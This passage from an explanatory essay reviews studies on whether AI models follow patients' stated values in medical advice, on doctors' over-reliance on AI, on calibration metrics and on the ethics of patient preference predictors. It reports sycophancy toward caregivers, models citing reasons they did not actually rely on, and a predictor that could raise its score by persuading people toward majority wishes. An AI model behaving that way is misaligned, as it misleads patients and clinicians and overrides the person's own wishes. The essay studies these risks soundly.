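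A model can also change its advice too much in response to stated preferences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, in cases where a caregiver asks on a patient's behalf. Under its grading rules, advice that respects a capable patient's informed refusal can be appropriate, but a caregiver's preference does not count as the patient's refusal. Basu's index does not make this distinction, so a model could score high either by responding appropriately to a patient's values or by giving in too easily.

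The defaults are also uncertain. Each model's shifts are measured from its default, which averages just two answers, one per vignette. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient, which could reflect a difference between the two fields or just between these two patients. No clinician checked the ratings, so one model's 2 could describe the same treatment as another's 3. Basu acknowledges most of these limits, calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 vignettes, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians. Newer models have also replaced the four tested in February 2026.

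### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the heart patient. With 13 statements each, that made 78 more trials.

| Remedy | What it added | Sensitivity | Moved as expected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.17 | 4 |
| Listing values | The model lists the patient's values and explains how each affected its decision | 0.15 | 4 |
| Decision matrix | The model scores each treatment on several criteria | 0.23 | 5 |
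| Opposite patient | After its advice, the model explains what it would tell someone with opposite values | 0.23 | 4 |
| Examples | The prompt includes rules such as less aggressive care for patients who put quality first | 0.23 | 4 |
| Ethics auditor | A second prompt asks for a review of the advice | 0.17 | 4 |
| Self-report | The model states its own default values before giving advice | 0.23 | 5 |

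None of the differences was statistically significant. The two best remedies each improved concordance by only one statement out of eight. GPT-5.2 also started at 4.0 for this patient, so it could move up by only one point in response to the four statements that called for more aggressive treatment.

The ethics auditor could not affect the ratings, because Basu recorded its criticisms but didn't send them back to the model for a second attempt. In effect, this condition reran the original prompt, and two of the 13 ratings still changed. This accidentally measures how much ratings vary between runs of the same prompt. Listing values and describing the opposite patient also changed only two ratings each, while the other three remedies changed five.

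Basu concludes that prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that developers may need to change how they train models. That may be right, because tuning a model on pooled ratings can make it favour majority answers. But Basu tested only one model on one vignette, which is not enough evidence to rule out that better prompts could work.

### A larger test, with doctors for comparison

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) replaced self-rated scores with choices between two treatments. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of an LLM, and two physicians approved each one. In one, a very premature baby on a ventilator has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want everything done, but some of the clinicians think the treatment has become disproportionate. Twelve models advised on every case ten times, and 25 American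 physicians advised on each case once.

The models were far more consistent with themselves than the physicians were with one another. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same advice at least nine times out of ten. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. A patient who asks the same model again will usually get the same answer, even in cases where a second doctor might well disagree with the first.

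Chandak and colleagues estimated what drove these choices with a logit model of the kind used in discrete choice experiments. Its features were four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. For each case, the researchers recorded which principles each option promoted or violated. They then estimated how much weight each adviser gave each principle and converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100%.

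Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight in the physicians' pooled choices but 6.1% in GPT-5.2's. Its weight was also below 13% for Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, and within the range of the individual physicians for the other eight models. Every case states what the patient or surrogate wants, so a low weight on autonomy suggests that this wish has little influence on the model's advice. The exact weights are uncertain. When physicians relabelled the cases, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

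A smaller test within this study comes closest to replicating Basu's experiment. The researchers reversed the sentences that expressed values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this changed the advice in 23% of trials. Merely rewording the sentences changed it in less than 9%, and running the original text again changed it in 3%.

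The models respond to what the sentences mean, but in about three-quarters of trials their advice stayed the same when a sentence was reversed. Some of that is reasonable, because a patient's wish is only one consideration and some of the reversed sentences concerned harm or fairness instead. The physicians saw only the original cases, so the study did not measure how often a doctor's advice would change in response to the same reversals.

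*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that may never burst, with each case framed in four ways. Every chatbot most often advised leaving the aneurysm alone under all four framings. But when the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit to a recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. No chatbot did so when the case was written in the third person. Declining can be sensible when the choice depends on what the patient values, provided the chatbot then helps her work it out.

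### Following somebody else's values

Other researchers have tested whether models choose as a particular person would. The earliest medical tests concerned triage, deciding which patient to treat first, so the values were the medic's, not the patient's.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage dilemmas and a method for describing the desired values in the prompt. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) reused both with four newer open models. In one dilemma, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without instructions, a model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When the prompt told it to consider who deserved help, it chose the other person.

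Across six values, including fairness and aversion to risk, such prompts raised accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. The 50% is what a model would score if the researchers tested each dilemma with opposite targets and it always gave the same answer. On that assumption, and if the model never switched the wrong way, the share of dilemmas in which it switched, s, follows from

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × 0.5

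An accuracy of 75% then means the model changed its answer in half the dilemmas, and 66% means it did so in about a third. Even with a direct instruction, these models often gave the same answer to people with opposite values.

Showing a model examples of a person's choices can work less well than giving it instructions. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, July 2024) tested three chatbots on which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs a doctor should see first, using Kohane's own choices as the standard. Kohane then showed the chatbots 100 more of these choices and tested them again.

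| Chatbot | Kappa before examples | Kappa after examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Agreement beyond chance was low throughout, and two of the three chatbots agreed with Kohane less after seeing the examples. Each chatbot was run only three times and results varied widely between runs, so these changes may be mostly noise. Kohane also did not report how often he would repeat his own choices, so the highest achievable score is unclear.

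Kohane's summary measure, the Alignment Compliance Index, adds the change in a model's agreement with the target person to the change in its agreement with itself. A model can therefore score higher by becoming more consistent even if it agrees less with that person, which doesn't help a patient. When GPT-4o was instructed to decide by the years of healthy life at stake, its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but it got the highest index in the study, 1.07, because it now gave identical answers every time.

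The best scores come from a simpler task. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, invented three people with low, moderate and high tolerance for risk and had models choose insurance plans for them. They prompted each language model five times to choose as the target person and five times as the other two, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. GPT-5 matched 89.5% of the target choices, while GPT-4 and an older kind of AI system that reasons from stored cases each matched 89.2%.

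Both language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme people and clearly worse for the moderate one. If GPT-5 made no mistakes about the extremes, its overall score of 89.5% implies about 69% for the moderate person (3 × 89.5 − 200). Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also describe the extremes. The people were synthetic, each with a single trait, and a formula determined the correct answers.

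Real patients tend to fall between these extremes. Susan may put quality of life first but still accept a hard month of treatment for two more good years. The patient statements in Basu's study were also all one-sided, so neither study shows how models handle a patient with mixed preferences.

### Labels for a model's defaults

If models start from different defaults, labels could tell doctors and patients what those defaults are. A 2026 article in *NEJM AI*, led by Kohane, proposes such labels, called "Values In the Model", according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. The article came out of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in healthcare. The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics (2025) reports that the project's 2025 conference included clinicians, lawyers, ethicists, technology specialists and patient advocates.

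*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer might recommend waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the patient would have no obvious way to spot the financial motive.

A label would show whether a system tends to recommend aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it puts the patient's autonomy above preventing harm, and whether its developer had deliberately tuned it towards, say, more procedures or lower costs. The developer would supply some of this information, and the rest would come from testing the system on a large library of vignettes that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had also answered. A label could then show, for example, that a system usually agrees with most insurers but not with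 most patients. The library would need regular updates, because its vignettes would probably end up in the training data of later models.

Basu offers the default ratings as a prototype for such labels, but they would give Claude and Gemini the same 2.0, even though only Claude's rating changed for the patient who put quality of life first. A useful label would therefore report both a model's default rating and how the model responds to stated values, with separate results for each field of medicine.

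Labels would also go out of date quickly. Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.2. The weight on autonomy had risen from 6.1% to 12.0%. The usual recommendation had changed in six of the 50 cases, and a hospital that relied on the old label would have been wrong about the advice in those cases.

Kohane also wants developers to adjust models' defaults. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes his Human Values Project, which tests how well models' decisions match those of different communities, from rural India to Chinese and American cities. It also tests whether developers can tune models to local values. Such tuning would replace a general default with a local one, so a patient whose values differ from her neighbours' would still depend on how the model responds to what she tells it.

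## Why do wrong predictions go unnoticed?

Suppose developers fine-tuned a model on S's messages, and it wrote, with her favourite expressions, that she wouldn't want the feeding to continue. Her husband might recognise her way of writing. But most people wouldn't want treatment in a persistent vegetative state, so the model could have given that answer without learning anything about what S wanted.

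Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that even a fine-tuned P4 could fall back on the most common view in its original training data while using the patient's own words. Its answer would sound personal and confident but hide the patient's actual wish. They add that language models sometimes take opposite positions when someone rewords the question, and that nobody would rely on a relative who did that.

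There is now evidence that models fall back on population norms, because digital twins have often given near-average answers despite plenty of personal data. But the argument also depends on the assumptions that a model can copy someone's style without their opinions and that readers will believe its answer.

### The patient's voice, the majority's answer

*Individual Turing Test* (2026) supports the first assumption, though its panels were tiny. Judges chose between a volunteer's real replies and AI imitations built from the volunteer's private messages. Five strangers found some imitations at least as plausible as the real replies, while seven acquaintances picked the real replies most often. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues report that fine-tuning captured the volunteer's everyday style better, but methods that looked up relevant messages did better on personal opinions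 and preferences. This is close to the split Starke and Jox feared, and Earp and colleagues would build the P4 by fine-tuning.

The acquaintances' success is only partly reassuring, because they saw the real replies next to the imitations, while S's family would see only the model's answer.

Wellyanto and colleagues ran a similar contest as a live chat. A friend or colleague of one of the researchers talked to two hidden players and had to say which was the researcher. One player in every round was an AI system with access to ten years of the researcher's messages. The judge picked the AI in 7 of 20 rounds against the real researcher, and in 7 of 10 against a human friend who was also pretending. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Even a clear win would not show that the system knew what the researcher valued, because the game's topics include rescuing a baby elephant from the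 roof of a skyscraper.

People also tend to accept vague, general statements as specific to them, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested this with 238 people who played an investment game and then read predictions about their future investing. The researchers had made up all the predictions but attributed them to AI, astrology or personality psychology. A typical participant rated a flattering AI prediction about 5.1 out of 7 for validity and slightly higher for how personal it was. Unflattering predictions scored about 1.2 points lower on validity.

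A statement that S "valued her independence and would not have wanted to suffer" could seem just as personal, although it fits nearly everyone. Her husband may judge a prediction about her more critically than people judge flattering predictions about themselves. But if people doubt bad news more than good news, he might accept a prediction because he hopes it is true.

### Too much trust and too little

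A confident tone seems to matter less than Starke and Jox suggest. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and tone had little influence on their opinions. Five of the answers were inaccurate, and 11% to 36% of participants rated each one as accurate. This is weak evidence about tone, because the researchers did not vary tone and accuracy separately and no clinician checked which answers were accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes people rely too much on AI, but calls the effect plausible.

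There is better evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, however it is worded. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations.

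Wrong predictions can be harder to notice after a run of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

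A preference predictor can earn the same kind of trust without using any information about individual patients. In the Swiss survey, 92.2% of respondents said they would forgo measures that only prolonged life after a devastating illness. A tool that predicted this for everyone would have a 44% chance of being right about ten people in a row (0.922¹⁰). A hospital that tested it on ten patients who could confirm its predictions might well conclude that it could infer individual preferences.

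Evidence shown alongside the advice can also mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows what they did when their first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right.

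| Did a cited source seem to support the AI's answer? | Wrong doctors who took the AI's correct advice | Right doctors who resisted the AI's wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| No | 34.0% | 92.0% |

The 34.8% is only eight of 23 decisions. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have found the source convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, the pattern matters for preference predictors, because a quotation from a patient's emails serves as a citation. An email in which S called hospitals depressing could persuade a doctor that she would refuse the feeding, although it is almost no evidence that she would.

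Other studies found that people rely too little on AI. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The surrogates who used P4-DT likewise ignored most of its good advice.

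People do not always defer to AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients rarely sided with AI when it disagreed with their doctor. Most asked for clarification, considered the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor.

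People can't easily tell which AI advice to follow. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups felt more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Feeling influenced was therefore a sign that students had changed their answers, whether or not the changes were improvements.

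Doctors in the diagnosis studies could check the advice against their medical knowledge. A doctor who has never met S has no comparable knowledge of what she wanted, and will rarely learn afterwards whether the prediction was right. This probably makes doctors more likely to over-rely on a preference predictor than on diagnostic advice. Relatives can compare the prediction with what they know of S, but their own wishes may influence which predictions they reject.

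Warnings about particular answers can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each answer. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

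The ratings averaged the judgments of three different language models. This works if the models don't all make the same mistake, but with preferences they might. If all three treat refusal as the usual choice for people in S's condition, they could approve a prediction that S would refuse treatment even if she wanted it.

### A good score without knowing the patient

A numerical probability can hide a failure to tell patients apart, even though it seems a more honest way to express uncertainty. Suppose a tool gives every patient a 65% chance of wanting resuscitation, and 65 out of 100 do want it. The tool is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often its predictions prove right, but its discrimination is no better than chance because it gives the same number to patients who want resuscitation and patients who don't.

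The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting "wants it" as 1 and "refuses" as 0, so lower scores are better:

Brier score = 0.65 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.65)² = 0.2275

Now suppose a second tool uses patients' own statements to divide the same 100 people into two groups of 50. In the first group 45 people want resuscitation, and in the second 20 do. The tool predicts a 90% chance that each person in the first group wants resuscitation, and a 40% chance for each person in the second. A third tool finds the same groups but is overconfident, and predicts 99% and 5%.

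| Tool | Accuracy | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for everyone | 65% | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 90% or 40% | 75% | 0.77 | 0.165 |
| 99% or 5% | 75% | 0.77 | 0.230 |

The overconfident tool has a slightly worse Brier score than the first tool, which uses no information about individuals. But its error is easier to fix, since developers could match the second tool's predictions by replacing 99% with 90% and 5% with 40%. No adjustment to the first tool's numbers could make it distinguish between patients.

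GPT-4's average confidence in its predictions for the simulated kidney patients was close to its accuracy, but a model that reported the same confidence for every patient could have done equally well on that comparison.

Good overall calibration can also hide errors that affect only patients with minority preferences. Suppose 90 of 100 patients want a treatment, and the other ten have clearly said in their records that they don't. A tool that ignores the records and gives every patient a 90% chance of wanting the treatment is perfectly calibrated and 90% accurate, but it is wrong about the ten patients whose wishes would have been easiest to find.

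Checking calibration separately among patients with a recorded objection would expose this, because the tool would predict a 90% chance that each of them wants the treatment when none of them does. Researchers have to define the groups using only what was known before the prediction. If they instead select patients because they later refused, even an ideal tool working from incomplete information will seem overconfident, because they have selected the patients whose evidence was most misleading.

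### Do the stated reasons matter?

Asking a model for its reasons may not help doctors spot a wrong prediction, because a model can mention a patient's values without using them. Every model Basu tested acknowledged the values it was given, even when its advice hardly changed.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested stated reasons more directly. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the clinical facts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one of those facts from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer had been correct (21.2%) than when it had been wrong (39.8%).

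Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and add plausible reasons afterwards. But some of the results may have a more innocent explanation, because an easy exam question can contain several clues that each point to the right answer, so deleting one makes no difference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) discusses the same problem in decisions to deny people's requests, where removing one reason changes nothing if another is enough for a refusal.

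The same could happen with Susan. If her heart failure and her dread of surgery would each be enough for a model to recommend hormone therapy, removing any mention of the dread won't change the advice, even if the model had taken it into account. Replacing the dread with a strong wish for surgery is a better test, because her preference and her heart failure then favor different treatments.

Asking a model what would have changed its answer is less reliable than running the test. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models predicted outcomes from data such as a patient's blood pressure, then described a change to the data that would have reversed the prediction. The changes usually did reverse it, but they were far larger than necessary. A doctor who relied on such an answer could conclude that only an extreme preference would alter the advice, when a mild one would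 have been enough.

Agreement between models is also a weak sign that their reasons are good. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the facts they cited overlapped.

### Checks that could expose the error

A prediction's wording, the model's average score and its stated reasons can't show whether the model used the information it had about the patient. To find out, researchers have to change the model's input and see whether its output changes, or score its results in more detail. Six checks would each reveal something different.

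| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Give the model no personal data | Predictions are as accurate as before |
| Swap in another patient's data | Predictions are as accurate as before |
| Reverse a stated value | The prediction stays the same when the value should decide it |
| Reword the question | The prediction changes |
| Score minority-preference patients separately | Most of the errors fall on them |
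| Let the model decline to predict | It answers just as readily when the evidence is poor |

#### Removing or swapping the data

Digital twin researchers have often used the empty profile as a baseline, but it can make personal data look more useful than it is if the model's default is bad. In the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, Llama's average error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 points to 0.68 when it had a user's posts. But drawing scores at random from a general population produced an error of 0.75, so the posts may mainly have corrected a bad default.

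Swapping in someone else's data has a different weakness, which *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated with news articles. A language model used six earlier articles to help sort each user's articles into 15 categories, and the researchers changed whose earlier articles it received.

| Earlier articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
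| A mixture from other users, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| None (a model trained without them) | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The random swap lowered performance by ten percentage points, mostly because it gave the model articles on the wrong subjects. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model knew a lot about each user. A model trained without any history was only 2.3 points worse than one with the user's own, and using a mixture of strangers' articles on the same subjects was less than one point worse. For users the model had not seen in training, their own history was only 0.65 points better than a similar user's, a difference that could be chance.

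A medical version could go wrong in the same way. If researchers replaced Susan's records with those of a 25-year-old with a broken leg, predictions would surely get worse, even if the model had learned nothing about Susan beyond her age and illnesses. A fairer swap would use the records of another woman in her late seventies with heart failure and breast cancer who wanted the opposite treatment.

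*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) avoids the problem by shuffling each person's own ratings, so the model sees the same items and the same set of ratings, but with the ratings attached to the wrong items. For someone who had answered ten treatment scenarios, this would preserve how often they accepted treatment but scramble which scenarios they accepted it in. If predictions stayed as accurate, the model would have learned only the person's general tendency to accept treatment. The shuffle can't test predictions for people who always give the same answer, like four of ACPAgent's 15 participants, because it doesn't change their data.

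A model's accuracy can depend on having the right user's profile. In *PRIME* (2025), accuracy fell on every measure when researchers replaced a user's profile with another's, even the most similar user's. They had first screened the questions with two small models that did not see the user's history, to focus on questions that needed personal information. This screening made the test more sensitive, but the result doesn't show how often personal information matters for ordinary questions.

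#### Reversing values and rewording questions

Basu and Chandak and colleagues have already tried reversing patients' values in medical cases. This tests whether a model responds to a plain statement of what the patient wants, but not whether it would infer the same wish from years of messages, as a P4 for S would have to do.

Researchers can check for the contradictions that worried Starke and Jox by rewording a question. When Bolla and colleagues rephrased their exam questions without changing the medical details, one small model kept its answer only 49% of the time, while the most consistent model kept it 90% of the time. A prediction about life support is clearly unreliable if it depends on phrasing. But a model can pass this check by giving the majority's answer for every patient, however the question is worded. In the same study, answers that a model repeated more consistently were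 less likely to change when the researchers deleted a fact the model had cited.

#### Scoring minority-preference patients

Di Cursi and colleagues calculated separate scores for people at the extremes, which revealed errors that the average had hidden. Doing the same for treatment choices requires care, because some apparent minority preferences are mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 people truly want a treatment, and everyone gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. On average, 4.5 people who want the treatment will say no, along with 9.5 who don't want it. About a third of the refusals will therefore be mistakes, and a predictor that was right about everyone's true wish would score only 68% on the people who refused.

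Asking people twice largely solves the problem of mistaken refusals. If the mistakes are independent, only about 2% of the people who refuse both times actually want the treatment. Researchers should also report accuracy for the majority, who want the treatment, because a tool that predicted refusal for everyone would be right about every patient in the minority.

#### Letting the model decline

A model that can output "not enough evidence" could return the decision to the people who know the patient. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which developers choose a confidence threshold and the model declines to answer when its confidence is lower. Developers count two kinds of error: declining when the answer would have been right, and giving a wrong answer.

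The threshold works only if the model's confidence differs between patients. The tool that gives everyone 65% would answer for all of them or none. The tool that gives 90% or 40% could decline to answer for the 40% group, where it is less certain. Its accuracy would then rise from 75% across all 100 patients to 90% across the 50 it still answered for, although its predictions for those 50 would be no better than before.

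Despite its higher score, the tool now predicts "yes" for every patient it answers for, so it is wrong about all five refusers among them. It also no longer answers for the 30 refusers it used to get right. Counting both wrong predictions and cases where it declined needlessly, it makes 35 errors instead of 25, so declining is worthwhile only if a wrong prediction is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless decline. That may well be true for life support. But a hospital that saw only the 90% would not know that the tool no longer predicted any minority preference correctly.

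Current models also tend to act on weak evidence when they should hold back. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, in conversations with 250 simulated users. A user might say she prefers savoury food and later mention exploring local bakeries, which leaves it unclear whether the preference still holds. People who read such conversations mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives. The models did so in 36.9% of uncertain cases, and in 59% they mainly acted on the old preference. When the preference was clear, their approach was suitable 83.1% of the time.

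The models could recognise a better response in the uncertain cases, choosing a suitable one 82.4% of the time when Dey and colleagues offered them four possible replies. General instructions about when to ask or hedge did not reliably fix the replies the models wrote themselves, but telling them which approach to take on a particular turn worked in 95% of cases. So a hospital could perhaps use a separate step to judge the evidence before the model predicts anything. The conversations were about everyday preferences, though, and a user can correct a wrong restaurant recommendation in the next message.

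## When should a predicted preference guide treatment?

Even if a predictor passed all six checks and gave a 90% chance that S would refuse the feeding, her doctors would still have to decide what to do with that number. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list three roles that Rid and Wendler proposed for a PPP:

- as a discussion aid, it gives relatives and doctors one more thing to consider;
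- as a weak default, doctors follow it unless a surrogate objects;
- as a strong default, doctors follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

S's husband and parents disagree, so one side will object whatever the prediction is. A weak default would therefore not resolve her case, while a strong one could override people who have known her for years.

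### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose the 90% came from a PPP and S would have refused. Her doctors might still have failed to respect her, because they relied on what other people want and not on her own reasons. *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (Sharadin, 2024) compares this to sentencing criminals by statistics. A court should consider what disposes this offender to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do, and doctors should likewise consider only what disposes this patient to want resuscitation.

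In *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor*, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defend the PPP and conclude that objections of this kind are no reason to reject it. One good reply is that many patients care more about getting the treatment they want than about how others work it out. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) cite research in which most patients preferred the more accurate way of predicting their wishes to one that spared their family stress. The comparison with sentencing is also imperfect, since a court imposes a sentence on someone who doesn't want it, while a PPP is meant to get patients what they do want. But nobody asked S about using a PPP, and this reply works best for people who have said they would accept one.

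Doctors already rely on what people in general want when they know nothing about a patient's values. They then decide by the patient's best interests, which Funer and Hempeler explain in terms of what a reasonable person would prefer. A population norm is legitimate evidence for that judgment, but presenting it as the patient's own wish is misleading.

The P4 is meant to answer the autonomy objection by using the patient's own data. Marchegiani describes Annoni's further objection that autonomy also requires taking part in the decision, so even a correct personal prediction is not enough. Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than getting the preferred treatment, but they think it can be respected to different degrees. On their view, a prediction based on S's own words respects her more than one based on her age and sex. That seems right, provided the model actually uses her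 words. If it falls back on the common answer, the P4 has the same problem as the PPP, and its prediction is harder to recognise as a guess about people in general.

It is also unclear what a P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. For example, they would give intravenous drugs to an unconscious patient who had always refused them only because of a morbid fear of needles. Susan's dread of surgery is harder to classify. Someone would have to decide whether it is an irrational fear or part of what she values, and that decision could determine her treatment. The usual accuracy tests don't fit this goal, because they score predictions against what people say they would choose, so a P4 that correctly discounted a fear would score lower.

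### Sharadin's case against the P4

Sharadin doubts that the P4 can work. Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are built to predict, so with the right data they should be able to predict medical preferences. Sharadin replies that climate models are built to predict too, but no amount of data would make one good at predicting whether a patient wants a ventilator. Language models' answers also depend on irrelevant features of the prompt, such as politeness and punctuation, and fine-tuning can change which prompts work. Finally, there are several ways to build a P4, and doctors would have no principled way to choose between versions that disagreed about the same patient.

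In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept that prompts are a problem but expect that testing them systematically and combining several will reduce it. They point out that the wording of a question influences people too. They quote another commentator on whether the P4 can work at all: "let's build them and find out".

P4-DT's 81.7% accuracy, published a few months later, is evidence that a language model can predict treatment choices, at least for 12 patients who had answered similar questions. It doesn't show that a model could do the same from S's emails. It also doesn't solve the problem of P4s that disagree. If one built from her messages predicted refusal and another built from her relatives' answers predicted acceptance, her doctors would have one more disagreement to settle.

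Sharadin thinks the moral problem is more serious. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve its score by learning what people want or by making their wishes easier to predict. Sharadin cites research on video recommendations, where people exposed to milder content may come to prefer more extreme content. Such influence matters much more when the choice is about life support. The 11 numbered concerns that Earp and colleagues answer in 2026 do not include it.

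A tool that predicts people's preferences could change those preferences if people use it while they are well. A P4 built after S lost consciousness cannot change what she wanted, though it could change what her family believes she wanted. ACPAgent's 86.7% agreement figure includes nine cases in which people accepted a recommendation that contradicted their earlier choice. A developer who trained a model to raise that figure would be rewarding it for persuading people. Common wishes are the easiest to predict, so such a model could gradually push its users towards the population norm. Developers can remove much of this incentive by scoring the model only on choices people make before they see its prediction.

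### Is the P4 either unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that a P4's prediction should match what the patient would have chosen and should rest on beliefs and values the patient expressed. If the records contain such evidence, the family can look at it directly, so the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the P4 is unhelpful, because it could be right only by luck or by using patterns in other people's data. For example, a model might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if that were true, it would not be a reason the patient had for refusing.

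Marchegiani's hardest example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life, she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. She recently told a close friend that she had doubts but kept them from her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the view that appears most often in Alice's messages. The model would then miss what she had come to believe, even though it used only her own words.

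Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would show Alice's family both views, with dates and sources. In one possible design, software splits her records into passages and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A language model rewrites the doctor's question as two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its negation. The software then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of each statement.

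One likely weakness is that the two statements are about the same subject and differ by only a couple of words, so their numbers may be very similar. A passage against life support could then appear under the wrong heading. The family would see Alice's exact words, so they could at least notice the mistake.

Showing exact words has drawbacks, though. A search for Alice's views on life support could reveal her sexual orientation, an affair, or what her friends told her in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The family might also be left with strong statements on both sides and no answer. Marchegiani considers this a strength, because a single confident prediction would hide a real conflict.

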